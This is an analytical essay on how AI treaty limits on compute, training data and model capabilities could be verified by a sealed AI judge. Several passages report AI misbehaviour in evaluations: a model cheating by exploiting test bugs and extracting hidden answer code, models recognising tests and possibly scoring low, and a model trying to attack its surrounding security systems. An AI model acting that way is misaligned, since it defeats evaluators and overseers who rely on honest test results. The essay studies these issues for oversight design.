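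Even complete records don't settle what "derived" means. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, Llama helped decide which documents to remove but did not write the ones that remained. A broad definition would count the whole corpus as derived from Llama. O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on sensitive topics with false information, hoping that training on them would make their model more ignorant. The rewritten papers were based on sensitive material and written by another model, although they were meant to serve the same purpose as a ban. They failed, and further training on them often raised the model's score on sensitive questions.

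Distillation has made the origin of training data a commercial and political issue as well. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for training. A company in Anthropic's position can see which accounts asked questions and what answers they received, but not whether those answers ended up in someone's training data. The accused developer is unlikely to show that data to a rival.

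One company could submit its output logs and the other its training corpus, and a sealed judge could run a program to search them for shared passages of at least 40 words. But a match would show only that the same text appears in both. A customer may have published Claude's answer on a website, and the developer's software may have collected it along with millions of other pages. A developer could also avoid a match by rewording the answers, or by using Claude only to score answers from its own model, since scores contain no passages to compare.

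Indirect copying is even harder to handle. Suppose developer B trains on A's outputs and publishes its model, and C then trains on B's outputs. C may never have had contact with A. If the ban covers any number of steps, it could reach almost every new model, because much of the web now contains text written by models. If it covers only one step, developers can evade it by placing another model in between.

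As with the compute spent on synthetic data, the parties could narrow the ban to outputs that a developer or its partner obtained directly from a named model. The verdict question would then be whether any such output, or a near copy of one, appears in the training corpus. Account and payment records would help the judge distinguish outputs collected directly from text found on the web. The question would have a definite meaning, though it would still miss reworded answers and scores.

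### Testing the finished model

An inspecting party might test the finished model for traces of banned data instead of examining the training records, a method called membership inference. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on, so an unusually high probability may indicate that the text was in the corpus. But some texts are easier to predict than others, whether or not they were in the corpus. Many earlier tests also compared older documents with newer ones that differed in topic and style, and those differences may have affected the results.

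Banaei and colleagues removed this problem with a controlled experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by type and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert into the training data. They then compared the resulting model with the Allen Institute's original, which was trained on the same data without the inserted documents.

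Among documents the model had seen only once, the inserted one gained more probability than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. This effect was too small to identify individual documents. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones, and an improved version caught 8.8 percent. No method that worked without a second model for comparison caught more than 1.6 percent.

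If one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, only 0.8 percent of the accusations a party based on the basic test's flags would be correct.

The test works better when a document appears repeatedly in the training data. It detected 79 percent of scientific papers that the model had trained on eight times, at the same false-alarm rate, although this figure rests on only about 100 pairs. The test also works better on collections of documents. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, at a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

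An inspecting party would struggle to meet the conditions for that result. It would need similar documents that the developer was known not to have used, and a comparison model that was nearly identical except that it had not been trained on the banned documents. Without these, training on related material can look like training on the banned documents. In the experiment, scientific papers that were not in the training data gained almost twice as much probability as the insertion itself added to the papers that were. A laboratory that trained on many permitted virology papers might therefore appear to have used the banned ones.

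Developers can also weaken the traces on purpose. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found that rewording the training text made membership inference tests less reliable, even though the model still learned the content. They conclude that these tests are not sufficient evidence by themselves.

The training record is stronger evidence than membership inference because a program can search it directly, and finding a banned file doesn't depend on how well the model memorized it. Training a good comparison model for membership inference would usually require the same record. Banaei and colleagues got nearly as good results with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, but with an earlier public version of the model they needed 87 pairs instead of 13. A judge that has the data and code to train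 a close comparison model can search the data instead. Membership inference is more useful when inspectors suspect that the record is incomplete, since signs of a banned collection would give them a reason to ask for the missing files.

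## Limits on what a model can do

Limits on compute, methods and data restrict how developers build a model, in the hope of controlling what it will be able to do. A treaty could also limit a model's abilities directly, which are usually what worries the parties. The MIRI draft, for example, defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But nobody can test a model for that ability, because a success would be the catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

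Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training. A judge can therefore check an ability only once there is a model to test, which may be too late. If a dangerous model already exists, an agreement has to control how people use it as well as how they train new models.

The draft allows some checks during a training run. Its technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, and can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft doesn't define "worrisome", so a judge could not apply that phrase, but the judge could run an agreed test on each checkpoint. Baker and colleagues mention evaluations at regular intervals of training compute as one possible rule. If the judge tested the model every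 10²³ FLOP, the model could exceed a capability limit unnoticed for at most a tenth of the largest run the draft permits.

Verification proposals often focus on what goes into making a model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, all meant to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres.

### Three questions about one ability

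A clause such as "no model may be able to break into well-protected computers" could mean any of three things.

| Question | What would settle it | Answers a judge could give |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model score above 20 percent on test T under protocol P? | The record of the test | Above, not above |
| Can the model do the task at all? | One genuine success | Yes, undetermined |
| Could it do the task with more effort, better tools or further training? | A success after someone has supplied them | Yes, undetermined |

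Only the question about the score is a formal criterion. The protocol lists everything the test's tasks don't specify: the version of the model, the software that connects it to the tasks, the tools and computing power it may use, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Once the parties have fixed all of these, a program can compare the score with the cut-off.

The other two questions match the danger more closely, since someone attacking a power grid won't keep to protocol P. But a judge can never answer no to either of them. The question about further training also has no natural limit, because enough training could turn almost any model into a different one.

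### What a hundred failures show

One success proves that a model can do a task, unless it succeeded by luck or got the answer without doing the task. A correct answer to a four-option multiple-choice question proves very little, because a guess is right a quarter of the time. A working exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system) is much better evidence.

Failures prove less. If a model succeeds in a share p of independent attempts, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still plausible after 100 failures, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

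(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

A model that has failed in all of 100 attempts might still have a success rate of about 3 percent. At that rate, someone who can make 1,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n for large n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 failures.

The calculation covers only attempts under the same conditions. If the test software lacks a tool the model needs, every attempt may fail for that reason, and further attempts would add nothing.

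Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a recent score of zero. Irregular, a security firm, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on 226 hacking challenges grouped by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 86, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, "Elite". If that group had contained 20 challenges and Astra had tried each once, its success rate on such challenges could still be as high as 14 percent.

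### How the protocol decides the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but it shows how much a score can depend on the protocol. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent under one protocol and 99.9 percent under another, in results published the same day.

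The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. With it, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

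ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. The table shows which results would break an imaginary treaty limit of 60 percent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Above 60 percent? | Provider Adapter | Above 60 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | Yes | 98.6% | Yes |
| Extra high | 59.3% | No | 98.4% | Yes |
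| High | 54.8% | No | 99.9% | Yes |
| Medium | 38.6% | No | 98.4% | Yes |
| Low | 17.5% | No | 98.0% | Yes |
| None | 35.2% | No | 96.7% | Yes |

A clause that limited "the score on ARC-AGI-3" would let each side support its case with a different correct figure, because a model's score depends on the harness used to run it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 percent, which people widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. TNW had made the same mistaken comparison in its own coverage.

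Requiring the highest effort setting would not be enough either. With the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, and with the Provider Adapter it did best at high effort, not at the maximum. The parties could test every combination of harness and effort setting and count the highest score. The twelve runs in the table cost about $360,000 in total, which is affordable for the few models near a treaty limit.

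The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, because all of them face the same conditions. For a treaty, what a model can do in practice matters more, so the Provider Adapter would usually be the better guide. But the developer knows its own model best, and a treaty limit would give it a reason not to look for a better harness. A public benchmark creates the opposite incentive. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI investigated. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations raised the scores. A developer that needed a low score to comply with a treaty might have left both settings off. The inspecting party should therefore be allowed to supply its own harness.

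A model's abilities depend on its tools too. ARC Prize also tested Astra while letting it write and run code, and Astra built programs for each game, including maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The protocol therefore needs to list the permitted tools.

The number of attempts can be just as important. A model that solves each task in 5 percent of attempts will score about 5 percent with one attempt per task and about 40 percent with ten independent attempts, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6.

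### Whether cheating counts

Even with one harness and one set of attempts, the result can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had this problem when evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

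METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task prohibits. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The table shows how different ways of treating these attempts would affect a verdict on a hypothetical 12-hour limit.

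| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Verdict on a 12-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Undetermined |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Success | More than 270 hours | – | Above |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. A cautious judge might return "undetermined" in all three cases.

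The best way to score cheating depends on which ability the treaty limits. An answer copied from hidden code shows little about a model's skill at software engineering, but finding that code is relevant evidence if the clause is about breaking into computers. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure would also help a developer whose model cheats a lot, because the lower score would make the model look less capable.

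The parties could have the judge calculate the score twice, once counting cheating attempts as failures and once counting them as successes, and accept a verdict only if both scores are on the same side of the limit. For GPT-5.6 Sol and a 12-hour limit, the answer would be "undetermined". Someone would still have to identify the cheating by reading long records of what the model did. An AI judge could do that, and a program could do the arithmetic. METR believes the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the protocol should specify the wording of both in advance.

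METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Human experts can turn to other evidence when a measurement fails, but a judge that has to answer a question about the time horizon can do so only if the parties have agreed on what else it may consider.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking

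Some developers already use capability thresholds that experts apply by weighing all the evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets such thresholds for the company's models. At the Critical level for cybersecurity, the 2025 text required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

A model reaches that level if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

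"Without human intervention" is close to a formal criterion, because a complete log would show whether anyone helped. "Many", "hardened", "critical" and "novel" would need definitions before a judge could apply them. Both conditions also depend on what the model can do, so failed attempts would not prove that either condition is unmet.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. If a verdict question had asked whether Astra was at the Critical level, the answer would have been "undetermined" for 25 days and then "yes".

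On 7 August, before it had a final answer, OpenAI was already pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had taken a similar approach in December 2025, when it planned for every new model as though it could reach High, the level below Critical, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A treaty could likewise require precautions when the answer is "undetermined" without treating that answer as a violation.

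OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have encountered those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

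These successes are good evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. It is less clear that a few cases in browsers and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. A rival government could disagree based on the same evidence, and neither side could prove the other wrong. If the threshold had instead been one solved challenge in Irregular's Elite group, Astra would not have met it.

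Treaty parties could replace the threshold with a formal question: "Within 48 hours and without human help, did the model produce a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in at least five of these ten systems?" A program could check whether each exploit worked, and the parties could compare the flaws with public records. But a failure might only mean that a system had no flaw left to find.

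If a model succeeded, the sealed environment would also contain working exploits for software that people rely on, which is another difficulty. OpenAI is reporting Astra's two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers. If the environment released only a verdict, nobody could report the flaws found inside it, so the parties would have to agree on a separate way to get them fixed.

### Models that recognise a test

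A test score can understate what a model can do, for example if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The evaluator METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Apollo Research, another evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the model's reasoning about how someone will grade its work.

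These findings make a low score weaker evidence than a high one, though none of them proves that a model deliberately did worse on a test of its abilities. A model that scores above the limit without luck or cheating has the ability, but one that scores below it may either lack the ability or not have used it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for either tests that overcome this problem or a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. Treaty parties could allow for the problem by setting the cut-off well below the level they consider dangerous. If they expected serious harm from a model that solved half the tasks, they might set the cut-off at 20 percent.

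Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but by the same calculation as before, 100 clean tests would still be compatible with a rate of 3 percent. On 9 September, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. METR has warned that if future models misbehave much less often in tests, the reason could be that they have learned to evade detection.

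### A clause that a judge could apply

A usable clause has to state all of these choices. The example below, about hacking, uses an invented test and illustrative numbers.

*No party may allow the release of a model that scores above 20 percent on Cyber Test 1, unless the technical body has authorised the release. The following conditions apply.*

1. *Test.* Cyber Test 1 consists of 200 tasks. The technical body publishes a hash of the tasks and keeps the tasks themselves secret from developers.
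2. *Model.* The developer submits the weights it intends to release, together with a version that does not refuse hacking tasks. The test uses the second version.
3. *Protocol.* The model takes the test once with each of three harnesses: a standard one, the developer's own and one from the inspecting party. An annex lists the permitted tools and the exact prompts. The highest of the three scores counts.
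4. *Effort budget.* The model gets ten attempts at each task and may use up to 5 million tokens per attempt. It runs at whichever reasoning setting did best in a trial on 20 other tasks.
5. *Scoring.* A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The judge identifies attempts that broke the rules, and a program calculates the score with those attempts as failures and again as successes.
6. *Cut-off.* The answer is "above" if both scores exceed 20 percent and "not above" if neither does. Otherwise it is "undetermined".
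7. *Expiry.* The verdict expires after 90 days, or as soon as the developer changes the weights. The test expires after one year.

The verdict question is then "Did this model score above 20 percent on Cyber Test 1 under these conditions?" A sealed environment suits this question well because the developer wants to keep the weights secret and the technical body has to keep the tasks secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them.

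The clause specifies a version without refusals because a refusal doesn't show whether the model can do the task. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation. The judge would also need evidence that the versions with and without refusals are otherwise the same, such as the code and logs of the training that removed the refusals.

The test would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. Ten attempts at each of 200 tasks in each of three harnesses, with up to 5 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 30 billion tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than half a percent of the compute for the largest training run the MIRI draft permits.

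Each harness gets only one official run, so a developer can't repeat the test until chance produces a low score. If a model had a 20 percent chance of solving each task within its ten attempts, it would solve 40 tasks on average, but 95 percent of runs would fall between about 29 and 51.

The verdict needs an expiry date because a model's score can rise without any change to its weights, as it did when OpenAI switched on two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. New models can also make an old test useless within months. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, where players break into deliberately vulnerable systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. Once most models score close to 100 percent, the parties can no longer use the test to tell them apart and have to replace it.

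Even with all these conditions, the clause covers only the kinds of hacking in the test, so a model could comply and still be dangerous in biology. The clause also applies only to release, so a government could use the model internally without submitting it. As with compute, someone would also have to show that the limit addresses the danger, and Baker and colleagues consider existing evaluations of AI risks limited.

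Training after the verdict is especially a problem if the developer publishes the weights. Anyone could then train the model further on hacking, and neither the developer nor the inspecting party could withdraw the copies already in circulation. The parties could require a second test after a fixed amount of extra training on hacking tasks. This would turn part of the question about further training into a question about a score, but only for the training method and amount they chose.

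The answer itself could also be sensitive. If the judge answered "above", the inspecting party would learn that a rival has a model capable of serious cyberattacks. The rival's defence ministry might consider that a bigger secret than its compute total. A state might refuse such a test for its military models even if it fully trusted the seal.

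## Choosing between formal criteria and judgment

Many of the clauses examined so far contain words the judge must interpret, such as "significantly" or "worrisome". Negotiators can replace these words with numbers and lists, or keep them and rely on the judge's interpretation. Legislators face the same choice when they write laws.

### Rules and standards

In legal theory, a rule settles in advance what conduct is allowed, while a standard leaves that decision to whoever applies the law to a case. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, but a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards which speeds were excessive. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by their costs and their effects on behaviour.

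Rules usually take more work to write, because legislators have to work out the right answer for many situations in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because each driver has to guess what speed a court would call excessive and each court has to decide afresh. The choice therefore depends on the number of cases. If a rule takes D more days of work to write than a standard and saves c days in each case, it takes less work overall after D/c cases. For example, if negotiators spend an extra 600 working days on a precise definition that saves lawyers and engineers 15 days of argument per training run, the time saved equals the extra time spent after 40 runs.

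People can also find out more easily what a rule requires, so they are more likely to act on it. But a rule can produce errors. It may be overinclusive and forbid harmless conduct, such as driving at 60 on an empty road, or underinclusive and allow dangerous conduct, such as driving at 50 in fog. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. A rule with different limits for fog, rain and darkness would produce fewer errors, but it would take more effort to write and to follow.

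### What changes with a sealed judge

A formal criterion is a rule, and a judgment-based criterion is a standard that the judge must interpret. A sealed judge makes standards less work to apply, since a model can read a large file far faster than a panel of experts. But the verdicts are no easier to predict, so a developer planning an expensive run still has to guess how the judge will apply a term like "substantially". The parties could let developers submit a plan for an advance verdict, but a developer allowed unlimited verdicts could adjust the plan until it passes. One advance verdict per run would be a reasonable compromise.

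Courts gradually make standards more predictable by publishing their reasons, which later courts follow. A sealed judge releases no reasons and keeps no memory, so developers learn hardly more from its hundredth verdict on a clause than from its first. The parties would have to supply precedents themselves, for example by attaching twenty decided cases to the clause.

A formal criterion gives the same answer whoever applies it. Engineers from both sides can recount the chips or recalculate the total. With a judgment-based criterion, the answer depends on the model, and its interpretation may change with small changes in wording. If the parties replace the judge with a newer model, the meaning of the clause can change without an amendment.

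These are good reasons to prefer numerical caps, as Scher and colleagues do. They expect caps to prevent disputes over qualitative language. The case for caps is stronger with a sealed judge than with a court, because the losing side cannot read a sealed judge's reasoning and look for a mistake.

Shumailov and colleagues, by contrast, propose using a model because some tasks have no precise definition. In one of their examples, several research groups want to know whether they are working on the same problem without revealing their projects. Each group submits a list of its projects in ordinary language, and the model returns a single yes or no. It's hard to see how anyone could write a formal test for this, since one group may call its project "cheaper training" and another may call the same idea "a new optimiser". A treaty that restricts research raises similar questions. If negotiators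 insisted on formal criteria throughout, they would have to drop those questions or answer them badly.

### Activity just under the limit

When a limit is a published number, everyone knows exactly how far they can go. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and Britain, the United States and Japan all then built cruisers close to both limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded a certain speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The following month Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of a restricted chip with the data rate reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the United States dropped the data-rate test and tightened the rule.

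Limits can also push effort into things nobody thought to limit. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) gives the example of the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted Germany's conventional weapons and inadvertently encouraged it to invest in rockets.

A developer who uses 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's limit, complies with it, and no harm follows if the drafters set the limit well below the dangerous level. The problem is a developer who stays under the limit only nominally, for example by splitting one large run into a chain of small ones that each start from the previous run's weights.

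A standard is harder to evade in this way because nobody knows exactly where the line is, but that uncertainty would also lead some honest developers to abandon permitted work to be safe. The draft backs up its numerical thresholds with a standard, restricting training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". A judge can't establish what a method's designer intended, but it could report whether the file contains a chain of small runs like the one above, and people could then investigate the reason for it.

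### How fast a compute limit loosens

Better training methods weaken a fixed compute limit even if everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall in the operations needed for a given capability. This figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table shows how many FLOP the original methods would need to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run that uses methods from one, two or three years later.

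| Time since the parties set the limit | Halving every 14 months | Threefold fall per year | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At the middle rate, a developer could train an equally capable model within the draft's limit after one year. The limit on unmonitored chips would become less protective at the same rate, and would have to fall from 16 H100s to 0.6 of an H100 to give the same protection after three years.

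The statistical range doesn't capture all the uncertainty in these figures. The study covered language models from 2012 to 2023, and the pace of progress may have changed since. The draft's research ban would also slow progress if it worked.

Wording that relies on judgment, such as a ban on "dangerously capable" models, needs no new number when methods improve. But if the treaty banned models "significantly more capable than current ones", the ban would loosen every time a slightly better model appeared, so the parties should compare new models with those that existed on a fixed date.

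### Updating the criteria

The MIRI draft has a fast and a slow way to change its limits. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director of the technical body can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so each member has a veto. The slow way is a review conference, which the council must convene every three years. Between conferences, a compute limit might loosen by a factor of 27.

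Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it works less well for a limit that loosens by itself. Suppose the director cuts the limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP to make up for a year of progress. If either government vetoes the cut, the old limit returns on day 31, so a developer can avoid the cut by waiting a month. The draft doesn't forbid the director from reissuing the cut, but doing so every month would make the council's veto pointless.

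An automatic schedule would reverse the effect of the veto. The limit t years after the start could be

L(t) = 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ FLOP,

unless the council agreed unanimously to suspend the reductions. This is still a formal criterion, because a program can calculate the limit for the date on which inspectors approved the run. The fixed rate is the weak point. If progress were slower than expected, the limit would become stricter than the parties intended, and after a little over four years it would fall below the draft's threshold for oversight. The draft already lets the technical body test models trained within the limits, so the parties could adjust the rate each year according to the results of those tests.

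### The case for general wording

Numbers and lists can become outdated when someone invents something the drafters didn't foresee, and scheduled updates don't solve this problem. Canfil argues that efforts to remove ambiguity from treaties make it worse. His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of imprecise wording. Vague terms, such as "high", have blurred edges, while general terms, such as "vehicle", cover a broad category. A park that banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885 would have had no rule against the first cars a year later, while a ban on "vehicles" would have covered them.

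Canfil tested this on 450 lawyers and law students in a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. They read an imaginary treaty that limits each country's number of "restricted" satellites, then advised on whether a new satellite counted as restricted. Canfil randomly varied whether the satellite was ordinary or novel, whether the treaty's definition was specific or imprecise, and whether the client was a neutral registration office or the government that had invented the satellite. The novel satellite followed a path that never quite repeats, governed by the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon. The specific definition referred to a "planetary barycenter", the centre of mass that an ordinary satellite circles, and the imprecise one referred to a "gravitational centerpoint".

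Under the specific definition, participants classed the ordinary satellite as restricted, but usually argued that the novel one was permitted and that only an amendment could change this. Canfil reports an effect of 4.8 points on a seven-point scale. Under the imprecise definition, participants tended to class both satellites as restricted. Advisers to the government that wanted to launch the satellite did not differ significantly from neutral advisers in their conclusions, but they relied less on the text and more on the damage to the country's credibility.

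This is good evidence that a narrow technical term can let a new invention fall outside a treaty. It is weaker evidence about vagueness, because the imprecise version combined two general provisions with two vague ones, and no version was only vague. It is unclear how far the result applies to an AI judge, which could follow the text as the neutral advisers did but has no reputation to protect.

Canfil's example of success is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". When the United States used strong new tear gases in Vietnam, other governments objected that the ban covered them. A 1969 review for President Nixon found that opinion probably favoured this reading, and in 1975 President Ford renounced the use of tear gas in war. Ford's order stated national policy and made exceptions for some defensive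 uses, so it is clearer evidence that the general wording created pressure than that there was agreement on what the wording meant.

A verdict question should use general terms and an exact limit. The MIRI draft, for example, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. That definition would cover a training method invented next year, and a program could still count the operations. The phrase "significantly increase model capabilities", by contrast, is vague whatever method the developer uses.

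### The Chemical Weapons Convention's two definitions

Canfil contrasts the Geneva Protocol with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which lists chemicals by their structure. His main example is novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. In March 2018 someone used one of these agents in England against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. Novichok was not on the convention's lists, and Canfil concludes that other states could not allege a violation.

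This overlooks the convention's second definition. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. This definition also covers chemicals that are on no list, such as chlorine, which is legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. Within two weeks of the attack on Skripal, the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and the United States called any such use by a member state a clear violation of the convention.

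The lists determine which chemicals states have to declare and open to routine inspection, and here Canfil's criticism holds. A Western proposal to add novichok would have covered at least 300 billion possible structures, many of them not very toxic. Russia's counterproposal covered seven in the same two families. The new entries took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a novichok that was still not on the lists.

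A sealed judge could help apply both definitions if a chemical company wanted to keep its inventory secret. For the lists, the verdict question would be whether the inventory contains more of any listed chemical than the state has declared. Ordinary code could answer this even where an entry covers a family of chemicals, because the entry specifies the family's structure. For example, the entry that includes sarin limits one carbon chain to ten atoms, and a program can count them.

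The definition by purpose depends on intention, but it also includes a condition on types and quantities that a judge can examine. Suppose a laboratory holds 5 kilograms of a nerve agent and says it needs them to test gas masks. Its records show 50 tests a year using 2 grams each, or 100 grams a year, so the stock would last 50 years. The judge could answer whether the stock exceeds, say, three years' use for the declared purpose. A model would extract the amounts from the test records, and a program would do the division. A "yes" would justify an inspection, though it would not prove that the laboratory was making weapons. If the records were missing, the answer would be "undetermined".

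### One prohibition in three forms

The same structure could work for automated AI research, in which an AI system changes training methods, tests them and decides what to try next. The MIRI draft has no separate clause for this, though its restrictions on research would cover it. Scher and colleagues point out that it is much easier for inspectors to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous research. Here is a prohibition in three forms, with illustrative numbers.

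A formal criterion could say that no AI system may start more than 100 training runs in any 30 days with training code that it has changed and no person has approved. Runs below 10¹⁸ FLOP would not count.

*Judgment-based.* No AI system may do research that substantially advances general-purpose AI without meaningful human direction.

Under the hybrid rule, (a) an AI system may test changes to the architecture, optimiser, training data or scoring system of a general-purpose model only if a person has approved each change, and (b) the same applies to any other work to improve the training of such models. Work for a permitted purpose, such as running existing models more cheaply, is exempt from (b) if its type and amount fit that purpose.

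Suppose a company has an AI agent that rewrites the low-level software its chips use for language models. The company says it wants to run its customer-service assistant more cheaply. The agent tests 4,000 versions a month, each by training a small model with 10¹⁷ FLOP, which takes about four minutes on an H100. Every Monday an engineer looks at the best results and approves about three. After a month, the company's training runs take 12 percent less time.

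| Form | Question for the judge | Answer | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Did the agent start more than 100 unapproved runs of at least 10¹⁸ FLOP? | No | Keep each test small |
| Judgment-based | Did it substantially advance general-purpose AI without meaningful human direction? | Depends on the judge | Describe the work favourably |
| Hybrid | Did it test a listed change, or do other training work that doesn't fit the declared purpose? | Probably yes, unless the company trains the assistant regularly | Remove training from the tests |

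The project passes the formal version because every test is a tenth of the minimum size. Without the minimum, all 4,000 tests would count, but so would a student's agent fixing bugs in a tiny model and rerunning it 101 times. Adding up the compute of all the tests would stop the company from passing by splitting its work, though the parties would still need to choose a total that separates research from debugging.

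A judge could defend either answer under the judgment-based version. A person chose the goal and approves every version the company adopts, but sees only a tiny share of those the agent tries. The faster software lets the company run more experiments on the same chips, but it doesn't make a model more capable or reduce the operations it needs. The judge could honestly answer "undetermined", but then the company wouldn't learn whether it may continue.

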